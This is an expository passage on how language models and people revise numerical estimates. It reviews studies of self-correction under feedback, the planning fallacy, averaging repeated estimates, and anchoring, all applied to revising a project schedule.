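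Success rates varied widely among the 19 models. Averaged over three types of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4 per cent. Better first drafts do not explain all of these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B brought 84.6 per cent of them to the right length and Qwen3 14B only 15.8 per cent.

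In some failures, the model only reworded the text. For feedback requests ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, one of the Qwen models had a median change in length of zero. The text could still be different, so a reader who didn't count the words might think the model had followed the instruction.

Between 79 and 90 per cent of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. The researchers tried deleting the record of earlier drafts and feedback while keeping the current draft and its faults. For GLM-4 9B, this raised the share of runs that stopped repeating at the next step by 49 percentage points, but the share that eventually succeeded rose by only 5 points, to 8.3 per cent. Getting a model to write something new is evidently much easier than getting it to fix the faults correctly. When a schedule goes through several revisions, it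 helps to compare each one with all the earlier versions, since the latest may restore an old mistake.

Models can fail to correct their answers to harder problems even when the feedback is good. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions in math, science and general knowledge, and GPT-4.1 mini explained the error after each wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini could see the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution, but a filter removed the answer from its comments. The models had up to ten rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four. On difficult math problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

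The researchers had another model sort the remaining errors from two versions of Claude 3.7. On the four tests with reported figures, it attributed between 62.8 and 100 per cent of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. *Feedback Friction* calls the failure to use good feedback "resistance", but the word describes only the result. One possible cause is that the model lacks the skill to carry out the correction. For example, no model scored above 20 per cent on multiplication with unfamiliar rules, even after ten rounds.

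The cause of the failures remains unclear. Neither the models' initial confidence nor their familiarity with the topic predicted them. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Discarding answers the model had already tried and choosing among new ones helped but did not close the gap.

Results are similar for user feedback on more ordinary requests. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revising realistic examples resolved 70 per cent of the issues without feedback and 89 per cent with it. A small model improved more, from 26 to 53 per cent, but still left nearly half of the issues unresolved.

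The third step of the comparison catches this kind of failure in a schedule. If the review mentions the clash between migration and testing, the new version should start testing on day 12 or later and move any tasks that depend on it. The newest models did well in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, so they can probably make this repair once the review includes the clash, although the study tested texts, not schedules.

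Nobody can give such exact feedback on a duration before the work is done. A reviewer might suspect that 5 days is too short for the migration but not know by how much. A model that then changes the estimate to 6 days has followed the advice, though the estimate may still be too short.

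## People who estimate the same thing twice

Psychologists have asked people when they would finish a task, prompted them to think about it differently, and then recorded when they finished. Tests of models' revised schedules don't record actual finish times. The human results show that people share some of language models' weaknesses in revising estimates, and researchers could easily adapt the study designs to test models.

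### More pessimistic, but no more accurate

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The averages and correlations below cover the 33 students who had finished when the records ended.

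| | Best estimate | If all goes well | If all goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 33.9 days | 27.4 days | 48.6 days |
| Actual time | 55.5 days | 55.5 days | 55.5 days |
| Average error in either direction | 22.6 days | 28.2 days | 23.2 days |
| Correlation with actual time | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Students who finished by the date | 29.7% | 10.8% | 48.7% |

Imagining the worst removed about two thirds of the bias, but the average error stayed the same and the estimates were no more useful for distinguishing slow students from fast ones. Many of the students' best guesses were within 5 or 10 days of the truth, while others were far too early. The pessimistic dates were about two weeks later on average, which improved the guesses that had been far too early but made some of the accurate ones too late. A reviewer who lengthens every task in a schedule runs into the same problem.

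Buehler and colleagues had 78 students speak their thoughts aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work and only 3 per cent were about problems that might come up. Past experience accounted for 7 per cent, mostly occasions when things had gone well.

A further experiment tested the obvious remedy of having people consider their past experience. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments before predicting. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit and described a plausible way that could happen.

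| | No instruction | Recalled the past | Connected it with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average error in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Students who finished by the date | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past made no difference by itself. Students reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and then predicted that this time they would finish much earlier. Connecting the past with the task removed the bias, because estimates that were too long now balanced those that were too short. But the average error was no smaller, and the correlation with actual times did not improve significantly.

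Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to find bugs had a similar effect on GPT-5.2-Codex, so machines aren't alone in correcting the average of their estimates while failing to tell good estimates from bad ones.

The direction of the bias may differ between people and language models, however. The students underestimated how long their own tasks would take, so moving their predictions to later dates shifted them in the right direction. The agents in the *AgentTime* study mostly overestimated their own runtime, so the same change would make their forecasts worse. A model that starts a fresh session also has no memory of its earlier jobs unless someone supplies the records.

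Predicting for someone else had a similar effect to looking back. Another 123 students predicted when members of the first group would finish the tutorial. They were much more likely to mention past experience than the students doing the work. On average, they predicted 8.5 days, while the students doing the work predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Their average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students doing the work, but this difference could be due to chance. Presenting a schedule to a model as somebody else's might likewise produce a more cautious estimate, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

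### Warnings that did not move the date

When a language model reviews its own schedule, it can add several risks without changing any dates, and people do this too. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked each student to write a realistic, best-case or worst-case scenario for completing an assignment. The students gave the finishing date their scenario implied, then predicted when they would really finish.

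| Scenario | Problems mentioned | Date implied by the scenario | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.5 | 1.4 days before the deadline | 1.1 days before |
| Best case | 0.1 | 2.4 days before | 1.5 days before |
| Worst case | 5.9 | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before |

The students who had just listed nearly six problems made about the same final prediction as everyone else. On average, the participants finished almost exactly at the deadline.

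In a second experiment, students wrote three different scenarios for the same assignment, one after another. Only the finish date implied by the first scenario was clearly related to their final prediction. The third scenario would have been a better guide. On average, the students finished 1.0 day before the deadline, while the third scenario implied 0.9 days and their final prediction was 1.8 days.

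When Newby-Clark and colleagues varied the order in a third experiment, students' final predictions followed the best-case scenario whether they wrote it first or second, so anchoring on the first number probably doesn't explain the earlier result. The researchers suggest that people want to finish early and therefore disregard scenarios in which they don't.

A test with income tax returns supports this. Participants wrote an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about filing their own returns, and other people read the scenarios and predicted when the writers would file. The readers took the pessimistic scenarios seriously, predicting that those writers would file 6.4 days before the deadline, compared with 21.6 days for the optimistic ones. But they gave the scenarios too much weight, since the writers in the two groups filed about 13 and 11 days before the deadline. The scenarios contained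 little information about the real date because the writers had been told to be pessimistic or optimistic, and the readers knew this.

A model reviewing a schedule presumably has no wish to finish early, so this explanation may not apply to it. It could still do what the writers did and leave the migration at 5 days below a paragraph of warnings. It could also do what the readers did and move the date because it has just written a vivid story about corrupted records. The second review would pass a check for rewording because the date changed, but a story the model made up on request is a poor reason to change it.

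### Keeping both guesses

All of these experiments test whether a new estimate is better than the old one. Other studies average the two estimates, so the second can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. The students did not expect to have to guess again afterward. About half made a second estimate without seeing their first. The others saw their first estimates and were told to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggested each date was too early or too late, and estimate again.

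| Second estimate averaged with the first | Reduction in error | Pairs with the true date between them |
|---|---|---|
| The same student's, repeated | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same student's, assuming an error | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Replacing the first estimate with the second would have achieved little. First estimates were off by about 131 years, and second estimates, made after people were told to assume the first was wrong, were only 4.5 years closer, which may be chance. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from pairs in which one estimate is too early and the other too late, because their errors partly cancel.

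Call the error of the first estimate *e*₁ and the error of the second *e*₂. The average beats the first estimate if (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 is closer to zero than *e*₁ is. For a first estimate that is too high, this means

−3*e*₁ < *e*₂ < *e*₁

The signs reverse for a first estimate that is too low. Replacing the first estimate with the second helps only when *e*₂ lies between −*e*₁ and *e*₁, a narrower range.

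Averaging two estimates limits the harm from a bad revision but loses some of the improvement from a good one. Suppose the migration takes 12 days and the model first estimates 5. Averaging reduces the error if the second estimate is between 5 and 33 days, while replacing the first estimate reduces it only if the second is between 5 and 19. A second estimate of 25 days is worse than the first, but the average is 15, which is off by only 3. If the second estimate is 9 days, the average is 7, so the second estimate alone would have been closer.

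Researchers disagree about whether people need the special instruction. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the experiment, points out that the result depends on how accuracy is measured. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median improvement over all the questions, so a student who repeats more than half of the dates unchanged has a median improvement of zero, regardless of the other answers. The instruction's advantage disappears with measures that do not depend on how often people repeat their answers. The critique does not reject averaging itself, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight papers that support it.

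In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people the same general-knowledge questions twice and found that averaging the two answers improved accuracy more when time had passed between them. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that the delay made the errors in the two answers more independent because people had forgotten their first answer and the knowledge they had used to reach it.

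These gains are small compared with the errors in the thesis study. If averaging reduced the students' error of 22.6 days by 4 per cent, their estimates would be about one day closer. Averaging their best-case and worst-case estimates would have given about 41 days, still two weeks too short, because both were too low.

### Several estimates from one model

A new conversation removes a language model's first answer at once, so there is no need to wait weeks for it to be forgotten. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, used this to repeat the human experiments with models. They asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 each question 30 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compared ways of combining the answers. One set of 15 questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup. The table gives the average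 error for four of the models as a multiple of the true number, so 1.00 means an error as large as the true number. The single answer is the one the model gives with the randomness switched off.

| Model | Single answer | Mean of 30 answers | Median of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 1,587.59 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 3.12 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 4.80 | 0.81 |

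The median did best for every model, but it helped most where single answers were wildly wrong. GPT-4, whose single answers were the most sensible of the four models, gained almost nothing. Its median was still off by 100 per cent on average, because taking the median of thirty answers can't remove an error that most of them share.

The mean was worse than a single answer for three of these four models, because one absurd answer can outweigh the other 29. With two estimates, the mean and the median are the same, so the human method of averaging a pair does not protect against such an answer. Anyone using repeated estimates of a migration should collect at least three, preferably more, and use the median.

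Chuang and colleagues found the same advantage for the median on forecasts, including those of the 2024 US presidential vote in each state, though the combined forecasts for that vote still leaned towards the Democrats. None of the questions asked for a duration, but a forecast, like a duration estimate, is a number that nobody can look up yet.

Asking a model for several estimates in one answer takes fewer queries than asking for each separately, but the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in view, as Jhang (2026) points out in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one illustration, a model asked directly put the probability of a statement at 2 per cent. When asked in a separate session for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.9 per cent. The five estimates look like a range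 around a single opinion.

Asking a model to weight its estimates can also make them worse. On problems where a rule of probability determines the right answer, asking for five estimates with weights instead of five without raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging a given set of five by those weights rather than equally changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from the estimates themselves. Having the model work through the calculation in a few short steps nearly eliminated the error. Likewise, when a brief gives the number of records and the pace of a trial run, dividing the number by the pace is better than collecting guesses.

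A second copy of the model is also a weaker substitute for a second person. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let groups of models discuss their answers in tasks that included estimating numbers from pictures and forecasting sports results. Discussion helped groups that mixed different models but not groups of identical copies. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, too, another person's guess helped more than a second guess from the same person.

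None of this research compares repeated estimates with a revision in the same conversation. The nearest comparison is still Huang and colleagues' test on math problems, where a majority vote among separate answers did better than critique and revision. There appears to be no published test in which a model assumes its first estimate is wrong and estimates again, and the two estimates are averaged.

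Such a test would be simple to run on finished projects with known durations. The model would estimate each task once, and then again in three ways: after an ordinary request for review, after being told to assume the first estimate was wrong, and in a fresh conversation. The experimenter would score each second estimate both alone and averaged with the first. If only the averages were more accurate than the first estimates, a company should keep the old schedule's figures and average them with the new ones.

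### The pull of the first number

When a model reviews its schedule in the same conversation, the text it reads includes its own 5-day estimate. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Experiments on anchoring in language models have mostly used numbers that the model didn't produce itself.

How strongly an anchor affects a model's estimate depends on what the model knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on an index where 0 means the model ignores the anchor and 1 means it practically repeats the anchor. The median was 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, which the model could not know. According to the paper, the result for invented quantities may be reasonable, because the anchor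 was the only information available. The duration of a migration lies between these extremes, since a model knows something about migrations in general but nothing about the specific one it is estimating.

Thinking longer may not reduce anchoring. It did not reduce it at all in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). In the same paper, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions tested, but with so few questions the effect just missed statistical significance.

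An outside anchor might be evidence, but a model's own first estimate of 5 days contains nothing the model didn't already know, so treating it as evidence that 5 days is right counts the same knowledge twice. A second estimate of 5 days doesn't prove anchoring, though, because a model with the same knowledge and the same brief may arrive at 5 again without looking at the first estimate.

Planting the first number would separate the two. The experimenter shows the model a schedule as its own earlier work, with a short migration in some conversations and a long one in others, and asks for a review. Jhang's index for outside anchors would serve as the measure:

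index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

If the model revises a planted estimate of 4 days to 5 and a planted estimate of 16 days to 10, the index is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. Half of the difference between the planted estimates, measured on a log scale, would then remain after revision, even though the brief was identical. An index near 0 would mean the model had estimated afresh, but the new estimate could still be too short.
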